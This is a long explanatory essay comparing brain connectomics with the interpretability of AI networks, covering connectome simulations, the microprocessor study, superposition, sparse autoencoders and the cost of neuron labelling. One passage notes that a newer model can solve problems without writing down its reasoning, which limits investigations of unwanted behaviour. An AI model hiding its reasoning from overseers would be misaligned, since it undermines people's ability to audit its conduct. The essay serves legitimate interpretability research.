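Viren Jain, who leads Google's connectomics team, and Jeff Lichtman, a Harvard neuroscientist who also maps brains, write that interpreting the accumulated data is a "new, even more formidable challenge". Neither has an obvious motive to play down the value of maps. Evolution built brains from accidents and workarounds over millions of years, and a person working by hand may not be able to reduce the result to a simple model. There is still no full account of how even the worm's genes, wiring and behaviour are connected.

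Jain and Lichtman expect AI to do much of this work and propose a new definition of understanding to go with it. One test is whether a model built from a connectome, plus some physiological measurements, can accurately simulate a circuit's activity. Another is whether the model can predict the effects of silencing neurons, cutting connections or changing the strength of synapses. A third is whether an AI system trained on real connectomes can generate synthetic ones that are indistinguishable from the originals.

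Jain and Lichtman's remark about a more formidable challenge applies only partly to AI, because free access to the weights removes some of the difficulty they describe. A connectome omits synaptic strengths, the properties of ion channels, and the effects of substances such as dopamine that can reconfigure whole circuits. Jain and Lichtman hope to infer some of these missing values with machine learning. That inference is part of acquiring the data, and an artificial network does not require it. Their point about evolved workarounds, however, may well apply to training too.

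Artificial networks pass the first two tests as soon as someone has the weights. A researcher can simulate the network by running it, and can find out what removing a neuron does by removing it and running the network again. The third test is more expensive because producing a new network of the same kind means training one from different random starting weights, but a developer with the code, the data and enough money can do it. By this definition, developers already understand every network they have trained. Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko (2022) observe in *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial Intelligence vs. neuroscience* that people often call these networks black boxes despite having full access to every component.

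Interpretability researchers want more than a working copy partly because running a copy only shows how it responds to the prompts someone tries. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token prompts. Even if runs were free, nobody could try more than a tiny fraction of them, and one of the untried prompts could produce a dangerous response. An explanation is valuable if it covers prompts that nobody has tried.

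A copy is also of limited use after something has gone wrong. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that investigations of unwanted behaviour at Anthropic often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its situation led to the decision. Repeating the run may reproduce the behaviour without revealing the cause. The model's written reasoning may not reveal it either. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

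Lindsey's main announcement was that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from trying to explain networks completely to safety work likely to matter within 18 months. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had described a similar change at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems the team could address directly. Both teams had all the weights of their own companies' models, so lack of access did not hold them back. But both had urgent safety problems to work on, so their decisions are only moderate evidence about whether a full explanation would take too much work.

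Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a full explanation to match the network step by step, so that the intermediate values it gives for each layer are close to the network's real activations. Matching the final outputs is not enough, because a different algorithm could produce the same answers. An exact copy of the network meets the step-by-step requirement perfectly, which is why they also connect understanding with compression. Compression is not sufficient either, since a zip file is shorter than the original but not obviously easier to understand. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the assumption that people can understand the general algorithms that networks learn. They argue that interpretability is intractable without this assumption, and they call it a conjecture. Lillicrap and Kording's comparison with Go is a reason to doubt the assumption.

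The standard also depends on who is asking. Kar and colleagues point out that AI researchers want to know how a component contributes to the network's output, while neuroscientists who use networks as models of the brain want the component to correspond to something in a brain. A feature could meet the first standard and fail the second. The quantity I therefore has no single value even for one network, and anyone who estimates s has to say what kind of explanation they mean.

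### Segmentation, cell typing and proofreading again

The comparison with connectomics can also apply again at the level of features. If features are the meaningful parts of a network, a file of weights is less like a connectome than like the microscope images from which people make one. The file is complete and exact, but nobody has yet divided it into the right parts. Anthropic (2023) describes identifying the correct components as the first step in explaining a network, and considers neurons poor candidates because so many are polysemantic. Researchers then have to work out what each component represents and check the answer, much as connectomics teams type cells and proofread.

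| Step in connectomics | Counterpart in a network | What can settle a dispute about a brain | What can settle a dispute about a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | Finding features | The cell's membrane | No agreed boundary |
| Cell typing | Labelling features | Shape and connections | Inputs that activate the feature, and its effects |
| Proofreading | Checking labels | A closer look at the images | New inputs and interventions |

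Errors in interpretability match those in connectomics well. Segmentation software sometimes merges two neurons, and a polysemantic unit looks like a merge of several concepts. The software also sometimes splits one neuron into pieces, and sparse autoencoders can split a concept in a similar way. Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* explains that networks represent some things along curved surfaces, while each feature in a sparse autoencoder is a straight direction. No single feature captures the whole surface, so researchers have to piece it together from a group of features. Labelling, like cell typing, needs expert attention. It typically requires a human in the loop, according to the Kempner Institute's *Mechanistic Interpretability*.

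The match is much weaker for boundaries. A neuron is a cell inside a membrane, so when two proofreaders disagree about a fragment, at least one is wrong, and a better image could show which. That is why the fly team's second round of proofreading agreed so closely with the first. Feature maps have had no comparable success. According to *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams that mapped the same model reported different results, and a feature that researchers thought meant "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God. The Kempner Institute asks whether the extracted features are the network's real components. If a network has no definite boundaries between features, further checking may never produce agreement, which would make this step harder than its counterpart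 in connectomics.

Proofreaders can repair a neuron's shape before they know what it does, but researchers often discover a mistake in a feature's boundary only when they test its label and find inputs that don't fit. They may then have to find, name and check the feature again.

Supporters of the first view can answer that software will take over these steps, as it took over most of the tracing in connectomics. A program that labels a feature can also test the label immediately by intervening on the network, whereas nobody can stimulate a neuron in a slice of preserved brain. Cammarata argues, more radically, that the step resembling segmentation is unnecessary because neurons are already legible. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% more have two related jobs,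 and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. If this holds up, networks have clearer boundaries than brains do, since the file lists every neuron separately with its exact weights.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on where one sets the thresholds. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, praises the work but warns that the two figures in the much-repeated rise from 1.7% to 90% are not directly comparable. The 1.7% came from GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a new figure of about 70% for a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model. This is still a very large improvement, though Cammarata had better tools and may have used a different standard.

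Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind raises a different problem in the same Hindustan Times report, which is that a correct label can still be incomplete. A neuron that recognises pointed objects could also contribute to a harmful plan when it fires together with a representation of socks. Small gaps also add up. If 3% of neurons remain unexplained and are scattered at random, a circuit of 10 neurons has about a 26% chance of containing at least one, and a circuit of 100 has about a 95% chance.

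### Where the two views part

Some of the disagreement is about goals, because someone who wants a warning when a model misbehaves needs less than someone who wants to know everything it could do. Most of the rest is about factual questions that researchers can investigate.

One question is whether networks have natural parts. If independent teams using different methods keep finding the same parts in the same network, the weights already contain something like a finished map, or make one easy to produce. If the teams keep disagreeing, finding the parts is a major task that free access to the weights did not remove.

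The two sides also expect different results from attempts to shorten the description of a network. On the optimistic view, researchers should be able to write descriptions that are far shorter than the weights but still predict what a network will do on new inputs. Lillicrap and Kording's argument implies that on complex tasks, such descriptions will keep losing accuracy as they get shorter, however good the tools become.

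Interventions cost little to run, but choosing which ones to run and deciding what the results mean takes judgement. If AI models can do this reliably, the cost of interpretation will fall with the cost of computing. If people have to examine each part, the cost will grow with the number of parts, as it did for proofreading, and the forecast from connectomics will remain roughly right even though the weights were free. How often this work must be repeated depends on whether an explanation of one network still holds for the next.

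## What complete wiring diagrams have and have not explained

Biologists have had the roundworm's wiring diagram since 1986, but they still cannot fully explain how its 302 neurons produce its behaviour. A complete wiring diagram can fail to explain behaviour for two reasons. It may lack facts that matter, such as how strong each synapse is, whether it excites or inhibits, how each cell responds to its inputs, and which chemicals travel between cells that share no synapse. Or it may contain all the facts that matter, but nobody can find a short account of what so many parts do together. If the second reason is the main one, a much larger artificial network might be very hard to explain even with access to every weight.

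Free access to weights solves only the problem of missing facts, because the weights and the code that runs them specify a network completely. So if a brain map failed to explain the brain because it lacked facts, that failure is poor evidence about artificial networks. It would be much better evidence if the map had failed with no facts missing.

Running a simulation built from the map is a rough way to tell whether the map has missing or wrong facts, or facts that are hard to summarize. If the simulation behaves unlike the animal, some facts are missing or wrong. If it behaves like the animal but nobody can explain why, the facts are hard to summarize.

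### The worm's missing signals

The worm's wiring diagram was useful from the start. Bargmann and Marder (2013), in *From the connectome to brain function*, describe how biologists used it to find the neurons behind the response to a light touch. The biologists killed candidate neurons with a laser and watched which worms stopped responding. By 2013, experiments had identified a role in at least one behaviour for more than 60% of the worm's 119 neuron types.

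But nobody could have identified the important connections from the diagram alone. The neurons that sense a touch on the tail make 31 synapses with 11 classes of neuron. Only one of those classes is essential for the response, and it has just four connections with the touch neurons. Two are gap junctions, electrical synapses that let current pass directly between cells. For a touch on the head, the essential link is two synapses out of 58. Early guesses about how information flows through the worm were largely wrong.

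Bargmann and Marder argue that inspection failed because one diagram allows many different circuits. The worm's sensory neuron ADL responds to a pheromone. Its chemical synapses make the worm avoid the pheromone, but its gap junctions make the worm more likely to gather with others, and the diagram does not show which effect will be stronger. In a circuit of about 27 neurons that drives the crab's stomach, chemicals called neuromodulators, which spread beyond the synapse, can alter every neuron and every connection. Some synapses that are visible under a microscope do nothing until the right neuromodulator is present.

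Even two cells can produce different rhythms with the same wiring. Researchers used a computer to imitate inhibitory synapses between two crab neurons that do not normally connect. The cells fired in alternation, and the rhythm sped up or slowed down greatly when the researchers changed the strength of the synapses or the size of one membrane current.

*Mass Spectrometry of Single GABAergic Somatic Motorneurons Identifies a Novel Inhibitory Peptide*, a study of a parasitic relative of *C. elegans*, attributes slow progress in understanding small nervous systems largely to neuromodulators. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* presents a draft map for one class of neuromodulators, neuropeptides, based on which cells make each peptide and which receptors respond to it. The network is dense, and several of its hubs are neurons that few people had studied.

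Randi, Sharma and colleagues measured how signals travel through the worm's head (*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, 2023). They engineered worms whose neurons fire when light hits them and glow when active. They held each worm still, activated one neuron with a focused laser for up to half a second, and recorded the others, repeating this with another neuron every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes. With 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of all pairs in the head. In 1,310 of those pairs, about 6%, activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other. Their statistical test was strict, so the true number is probably higher.

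To find out what the wiring alone would predict, the team simulated the network using connection strengths from the map, signs estimated from gene expression, and standard assumptions about timing. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but overall the simulation did worse than guessing the same average response for every pair. The team then fitted the strengths and signs of the wired connections to the measurements. Agreement improved but remained poor, so wrong strengths and signs cannot fully explain the mismatch.

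Signals that travel outside synapses explain some of what the wiring does not. The team repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms with a defect in the release of neuropeptides and similar chemicals. The wiring predicted the mutants' responses better than those of normal worms, though still badly. Fifty-three pairs of neurons responded in normal worms but not in mutants, which suggests that they communicate without a synapse. The neuron RID has few, weak outgoing synapses, yet it strongly activated three types of neuron that the simulation predicted would not respond.

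Fifty-three pairs are only 4% of the 1,310, and the simulation's assumptions about how neurons respond could account for some of the remaining mismatch. The engineered worms also crawled at about a seventh of the normal speed. But some discrepancies don't depend on the simulation. Many pairs with a direct synapse showed no response. The measured responses also predicted the spontaneous activity of other worms better than either the synapse counts or the simulation did. Modellers have started to check their simulations against the atlas. For example, *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* compares the measured responses with those of simulated neurons stimulated one at a time.

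### Training a fly's visual system on film clips

When fly researchers know what job a circuit does, they can work around some of the missing facts by asking what values the unknown quantities would need for the circuit to do that job. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, tried this on the cells that detect motion.

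The researchers first combined partial maps of the connections in the optic lobe, the fly's visual centre, into one diagram of 64 cell types. The wiring repeats almost exactly from one point of the eye to the next, so they copied the diagram across 721 columns, which gave them 45,669 simulated neurons and about 1.5 million connections. Two simulated neurons connect only if the diagram has synapses between them.

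Then they cut down the number of unknowns. All neurons of one type share a resting voltage and a time constant, which sets how quickly the voltage changes. The weight of each connection is

weight = sign × strength of one synapse × number of synapses

The map gives the number of synapses, and data on the chemicals that each cell type releases and detects give the sign. The strength of a single synapse is unknown, but the team assumed that it is the same for every connection between a given pair of cell types. This left 734 unknown numbers, compared with well over a million without the map.

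Finally, they trained the model as engineers train an AI system. They played video clips to its simulated light receptors, and a small second network estimated from the cells' activity how each part of the picture was moving. The second network received only one instant of activity at a time, so it could not detect motion by itself. A program adjusted the unknown numbers and the second network's weights to reduce the errors. The training used no recordings from real neurons.

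The team trained 50 such models and compared the best ten with the results of 26 earlier studies. Experiments had already shown whether each of 32 cell types responds more strongly to light getting brighter or darker, and the models' median prediction was right for all 32. The models also correctly predicted that T4 cells detect the motion of bright edges and T5 cells the motion of dark ones. The models needed both the full map and training on the task. Those with the full map but random values for the unknowns still got the brightness preferences right but did badly on motion. Those trained on the task with only a coarse map, showing which cell types connect to which, predicted activity poorly.

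Because the team could inspect the model completely, they could trace the currents into a T4 cell. They found that fast excitation, combined with delayed inhibition from a neighbouring point in the visual field, makes the cell respond to one direction of motion and not its opposite. Earlier experiments on real flies had suggested the same mechanism. The explanation is short, but the team knew in advance which cells to examine. The model also made at least one clear mistake, predicting that Tm4 cells respond to flashes in the opposite way from real ones.

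Models built from the wiring map and trained on the task could still get a cell's behavior wrong. T4c cells detect upward motion in real flies. In the 50 models, T4c preferred upward motion in one group, downward motion in another, and no direction in a third. The groups' average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the group with the direction reversed had an error only 0.4% higher than the correct group. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 small networks on four tasks and likewise report that networks with similar performance can work very differently inside. In the fly models, keeping only those that matched the measured direction for T4c was enough to correct the predictions for two types of cell that feed it.

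Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar published a more general theory of this in 2025. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* summarizes the theory as showing that a fixed wiring diagram allows many patterns of activity, but that recordings from a small subset of neurons can be enough to identify the right one. If this holds for real brains, filling in the missing facts could take far less work than measuring every synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues, however, warn that recordings without deliberate stimulation often fail to determine a model's unknown values.

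How much a wiring diagram constrains activity also depends on how densely the neurons connect. Lappalainen and colleagues built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, hid the connection strengths, and tried to recover each network's activity from its wiring and its task. The correlation between predicted and true activity was 0.85 when the networks had 10% of all possible connections, but only 0.38 when they had 80%. When rough estimates of the strengths were added, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density. Exact weights are therefore most valuable in dense networks.

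### Simulating the whole fly

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons of the female fly brain without any training. The simulated neurons differ only in their connections and the transmitters they release. Each one adds up its inputs, gradually leaks charge, and fires if its voltage rises 7 millivolts above rest. The only adjustable number was the strength of a single synapse. At the value they chose, one synapse raises the voltage by at most about 0.04 millivolts, so roughly 160 excitatory synapses have to act together to make a resting neuron fire.

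When sugar-sensing neurons were activated in a simulated fly brain, the signal reached MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the feeding tube, in every run. With shuffled connection strengths, the signal reached MN9 in only 1 of 100 runs.

Of 164 predictions that the team could test in real flies, 91% were correct. That figure slightly overstates the simulation's predictive ability. A large share of the predictions were about whether activating a particular cell type makes the fly extend its feeding tube. Only 14 of the 106 types screened did, so always predicting "no" would have been right 87% of the time. The simulation was right 95% of the time, and 10 of the 11 types it predicted would cause extension did so. Outside this screen, 84% of the predictions were correct.

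The simulation also made a correct prediction that a person reading the diagram would probably have missed. Two groups of sensory neurons on the antenna connect to the same neuron in the grooming circuit, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. Both connections look strong enough to activate it. The simulation predicted that only the first group would activate it strongly, and recordings from flies confirmed this. Three inhibitory neurons probably cancel the second group's signal.

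Most of the failures the team could diagnose in the screen came from missing facts. Simulated neurons stay silent until something stimulates them, so inhibiting one has no effect. The simulation therefore missed a neuron that seems to work by releasing others from inhibition. It also missed Usnea, a neuron important for feeding that apparently depends on neuropeptides. Disabling a gene that flies need to process neuropeptides had the same effect as silencing Usnea.

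Two newer maps cover both the brain and the nerve cord, which controls the legs, so researchers can simulate the whole route from smelling an odour to walking towards its source. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, used the map of a female fly, with 172,433 neurons. They kept the settings of Shiu's team and connected the network to a simulated body with two fixed rules, one turning smells and approaching objects into sensory activity and one turning motor activity into steps. In nine arenas with walls, the simulated fly reached 95% of 32 odour sources. It reached 18% with a rewired network, in which each neuron kept the number and signs of its connections but had different partners. A random walk at the same speed reached about 7%.

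This is strong evidence that the exact wiring matters for finding a smell. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) similarly concludes that in the fly larva, the number and strength of connections determine the overall response, but the exact wiring determines where an input goes. The 95% figure is weaker evidence that the map alone produces the behaviour, because Minnick and colleagues also chose how certain output neurons steer the body.

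Before adding the body, they tested 15 pathways with known roles, using pass criteria they had written down in advance. Seven passed, four failed, and four either worked only after the team adjusted the simulation or gave an unclear result. In the escape reflex, for example, the signal did not reach the jump muscles until the team added the electrical synapse that the map lacks. Another pathway worked only once every neuron had some background activity. Two kinds of steering neuron that passed sent more drive to the expected legs but would have turned the simulated body the wrong way.

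The simulated sense of smell had a different fault. In a real fly, an odour activates 5% to 10% of the Kenyon cells, which help the fly learn about smells. In the simulation it activated 68%, and most of them kept firing after the input stopped. Reducing one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength brought the typical share down to about 7%. The fault arose partly because software had predicted that a neuron called APL excites the Kenyon cells, when in real flies it inhibits them.

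All these successes involve early vision, reflexes or simple navigation, where researchers already know the inputs and roughly what the output should be. *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (Seung, 2024) attempts the harder task of working out an unknown function from the diagram. Seung predicts that six cell types in the fly's optic lobe respond to the orientation of what the fly sees and help it recognise shapes. Researchers still need to record from the cells to confirm such predictions.

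### A microprocessor with nothing missing

None of these animals can show how hard explanation would be if we had all the facts. Jonas and Kording (2017) come closer in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, because they had every fact about the chip they studied, the MOS 6502 used in the Apple I. Enthusiasts had removed the chip's casing, photographed its surface through a microscope, and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, much as connectomics teams do with brains. The resulting simulation reproduces the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, and generates about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording used it to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which they treated as three behaviours.

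They began by removing transistors one at a time and checking whether each game still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for some games and not others. These transistors belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, which a game may or may not need while starting up, but a neuroscientist might conclude from the results that the chip contains transistors specific to Donkey Kong.

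Other methods turned up patterns that would look promising in a brain:

| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several "types", some linked to memory or to particular registers, the chip's small internal stores | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Relating each transistor's activity to the picture | Some transistors respond strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
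| Averaging activity over a region | Rhythms that differ by region and resemble brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past helps predict another's future | Several true influences, but in Pitfall none from the accumulator, a register for results, to the other registers | The accumulator does affect the other registers |
| Reducing all activity to six underlying patterns | Patterns that match the chip's clock and its read-write signal | Both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

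Even with every fact about the chip available, none of the methods found the short description of how it works that many computer science students learn. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, changes its registers or the memory accordingly, and repeats. Each step has its own circuits, which are made of simpler circuits, which are made of transistors.

*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, an earlier parable, makes a similar point about damage. In it, a neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers that someone has hit with a hammer and correctly concludes that the video card is necessary for video. This conclusion is useful for repairs, but it does not explain how the computer works.

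One objection is that other methods would have done better, and Jonas and Kording concede much of it. They used classic methods and recorded only the start of each game, so their data missed much of what the chip does. A game also uses many functions at once. Removing transistors could have been far more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation, but Jonas and Kording chose not to write such programs because biologists cannot make a brain do only one thing. Researchers can give an artificial network any input, so this part of the failure may not apply to their work, though their interventions can mislead in other ways.

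But someone who makes the chip do nothing but add must already suspect that it adds. Jonas and Kording write that testing the right structure would be fairly easy once somebody had proposed it, but that the number of possible structures is enormous. On their account, free access makes the tests easier, but people still have to come up with the ideas to test. The study doesn't measure how hard that is, or show that it would be equally hard for a trained network, which has no human designer and might be easier or harder to divide into parts.

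### How much of the worm's delay comes from missing facts

In *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, Haspel, Boyden and colleagues (2023) write of the worm, "Data was the limiting factor all along." Kording, a co-author, has also argued that unlimited data would not be enough to understand a brain. The two positions are compatible if a lack of data is still the obstacle to understanding the worm.

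Haspel and colleagues' main example is OpenWorm, a project to simulate the whole worm. Its members had fairly good information about the worm's muscles and the physics of its swimming, but very little about how its neurons affect one another. They could not work this out by watching the worm, because many different sets of neuronal properties produce the same behaviour. Haspel and colleagues propose to measure the effects directly, using up to 50,000 worms a year on a single set-up. They estimate that this would be enough to test the joint stimulation of all 90,000 or so pairs of neurons. They are arguing for a data-collection project, so they have a motive to blame a lack of data, but the signal atlas supports their view, since predictions from the wiring were poor and measured responses improved them.

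There is less evidence that facts about the worm are hard to summarize. Where biologists could intervene on a few neurons at a time, as with the touch response, they found short explanations. However, Haspel and colleagues treat a working simulation as a step towards understanding, with more work to follow. Bargmann and Marder, whose review is mostly about what wiring diagrams leave out, wrote that the greatest need in large circuits would be for methods that let people understand the data, and that collecting it would not be the largest challenge. This concern applies more to a mouse or a language model than to the worm, which has 302 neurons.

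Missing facts therefore probably explain most of the slow progress in understanding the worm. The 1986 map supplied only some of the facts researchers had to collect, because it left out synapse strengths, signs and chemical signals. The forty years since then are a poor forecast of how long it takes to interpret a system whose facts are all available. But they offer little reassurance either, because worm researchers have not yet reached the stage at which work on an artificial network begins. The microprocessor is a better guide to that stage, and the standard methods failed to explain it even though it had only 3,510 transistors and a small team of engineers had designed it in a few years.

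## What it costs to find and name the parts of a network

The engineers who designed the 6502 knew its parts before anyone photographed it, but nobody has a parts list for a language model, so interpretation starts with making one. Researchers have to choose units small enough to explain and then describe what each one does. Neurons are the obvious choice because the weights file already lists them, so finding them takes no work. But from about 2020 most of the field came to believe that neurons were the wrong units, and how much work this first stage takes depends heavily on whether that was true.

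### Why one neuron can seem to have several meanings

The doubt came from polysemantic neurons, such as the one in InceptionV1 that fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The best-known explanation, superposition, is that a network has to handle more concepts than it has neurons, so training packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts. Neuron A at 0.5 and neuron B at 0 stand for "dog", while A at 1 and B at 0.5 stand for "apple". The drawback is interference, because when "dog" and "heart" are both active, the combined values may look like "apple". Packing is therefore safest for concepts that rarely occur together, which tend to be unrelated.

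The packing gets much more efficient with more neurons. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Each of these directions can stand for a concept with only a little interference from the others.

People observe polysemanticity in neurons, while superposition is a theory about its cause. As the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, if a network represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must take part in more than one feature. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Two neurons could store just two concepts, one as the sum of their activations and the other as the difference, and both neurons would look polysemantic.

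Cammarata helped to propose superposition but now favours a different explanation, called recursive generalization, in which a neuron begins with one concept and adds related ones during training, as the "iy" neuron did in coming to represent "do it yourself". Its meanings are therefore related, even if the relation is hard to spot. Under this explanation, the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that bullet trains' noses and pool tables' corners also activate it, while round shapes inhibit it. Cammarata noticed the V in about five seconds, but had already spent thousands of hours studying the model, so hours can be a misleading measure of the work interpretation takes.

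The two explanations predict different things about small networks. If a shortage of neurons causes packing, shrinking a network should produce stranger mixtures. Cammarata trained an improved InceptionV1 at sizes up to 300 times apart and reports that the smaller versions have broader neurons instead, with one for cars in general where a larger version has several for particular kinds of car. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% are with a better architecture and the same size and training data. This is good evidence that InceptionV1's design made its neurons harder to interpret than they had to be. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have to store far more unrelated facts.

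Each explanation could hold in a different part of the network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, the signal that passes from layer to layer, rather than in the neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise, and that the residual stream needs compression much more. Qwen3-32B, for example, has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons, and all 1,638,400 neurons add their output to a stream of only 5,120 numbers, a ratio of 320 neurons to each number.

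### Training a dictionary of features

If concepts are packed together, researchers have to unpack them before they can label anything, and the usual tool for this is the sparse autoencoder. Take a list x of d activations, recorded at one point in the network for one token. The autoencoder has m features, with m much larger than d, and first works out how active each feature is:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

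Here W₁ is a table of weights, b₁ a list of adjustable numbers, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from the features:

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Training adjusts both tables and both lists to make the following as small as possible:

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term penalises a poor copy. The second penalises activity in the features, which pushes most of them to zero for any one token. λ sets the balance between the two. Neither term rewards features that make sense to people, but researchers hope that a sparse description will also be meaningful.

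The two tables hold d × m weights each, and training takes about six operations per weight per token, so

operations ≈ 12 × d × m × number of tokens

Training a dictionary of a million features on ten billion tokens, for one layer of Qwen3-32B's residual stream, takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations. A chip running at 40% of 10¹⁵ operations a second, a realistic rate for training, would need 18 days, which costs $1,300 at $3 an hour. Running Qwen3-32B to produce the activations costs about as much again, but one run can provide them for every layer. Dictionaries for all 64 layers would therefore cost a little over $80,000. By the same arithmetic, training Qwen3-32B on its 36 trillion tokens cost about $14 million.

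Storage is more of a problem. At two bytes per number, each token takes ten kilobytes per layer, so ten billion tokens take about 100 terabytes for one layer and 6,600 terabytes for all layers. A team can avoid storing the activations by using each batch as the model produces it and then discarding it, but it must rerun the model for each new autoencoder it tries.

These sums are small compared with the computing needed to find every feature. In May 2024, Anthropic wrote that doing so for its model Claude 3 Sonnet, with the methods of the time, would take far more computing than training the model had. The difficulty was rare concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all of London's boroughs, but Anthropic's largest dictionary, with 34 million features, had features for only about 60% of them. Catching rarer concepts takes both a bigger dictionary and more text for the concepts to appear in, and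 the computing required grows with the product of the two. For Qwen3-32B, 100 million features per layer and 18 billion tokens would already take as much computing as training the model. *The Beauty of Something Grown* recalls that Olah once worried that much of a network might be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

Nobody has since paid for a full set, and the case for buying one has weakened. The maps disagreed with one another, and according to *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, they generally did no better than simpler methods at practical jobs such as lie detection. A more basic problem is that sparse autoencoders have produced plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, according to work cited in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025). The title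 refers to a 2009 experiment that found apparent responses to human emotions in the brain scan of a dead fish. Text has a lot of structure, and a random network may pass it along. A tidy list of features is therefore poor evidence that anyone has found a trained network's parts, unless the same procedure does clearly worse on an untrained one.

Companies have also lost some of their early enthusiasm. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* presented a public tool for adjusting features in Llama-3-8B. The company had retired the tool by February 2026, though the model was rather old by then.

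Sparse autoencoders have found features that individual neurons did not show, even in InceptionV1, the network that Cammarata has reinterpreted. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied them to the network's early layers and found extra curve detectors that filled gaps in the known family. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into clearer features. These results count against the view that neurons are always a network's natural parts.

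*DUNE* (2026) describes a compromise that divides a polysemantic neuron's incoming weights among several subunits. The subunits add up exactly to the original neuron, whereas an autoencoder's copy is always imperfect. Most of the experiments were on image models. The language models were tiny by current standards, with 270 million and 600 million weights, but the team still had only enough resources to build one version of each configuration.

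If neurons turn out to be good enough units as they stand, nobody needs to train a dictionary to find the parts, and the only remaining work is naming them.

### Labels for a fraction of a cent

Most automated labelling follows a method that an OpenAI team used in 2023. The team gave GPT-4 the passages that most strongly activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL, and GPT-4 wrote a short label for the neuron, such as "words about the military". Given only that label and a passage, GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activation at each token. The closer the predictions were to the real activations, the higher the label's score.

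*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that more than 1,000 labels reached a correlation of at least 0.8 with the real activations, but the great majority missed what their neurons did. A looser standard requires a label to capture over half of the variation in its neuron's activity. Labels for 5,203 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, or 1.7%, met it. At that rate, getting one good label means labeling about 59 neurons.

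Labelling a feature has become much cheaper. In July 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $200,000 with earlier methods, $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and $1,300 with the open-weight Llama 3.1. Much of the saving came from cheaper scoring, in which a model judges whether a label fits a passage instead of predicting the feature's activation on every token. Models of that quality are cheaper now, but newer labelling methods use them more often. *NeuronScope* (2026), for instance, describes several AI agents that separate a neuron's meanings, label each one, and revise the labels after checking them against the neuron's activity. These labels predict activity better than labels written in a single pass.

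The table applies these prices to all 1,638,400 neurons of Qwen3-32B and lists them alongside the half hour a proofreader spends on a fly neuron. The one-dollar price for an agent that runs its own experiments is a guess.

| Who writes the label | Cost per neuron | Cost for Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, at 2024 prices | 0.09 cents | $1,400 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 2024 prices | 0.57 cents | $9,300 |
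| A model using the methods before 2024 | 13 cents | $220,000 |
| An AI agent that runs experiments | $1 | $1.6 million |
| A person, half an hour at $10 an hour | $5 | $8.2 million |
| A researcher, half an hour at $50 an hour | $25 | $41 million |

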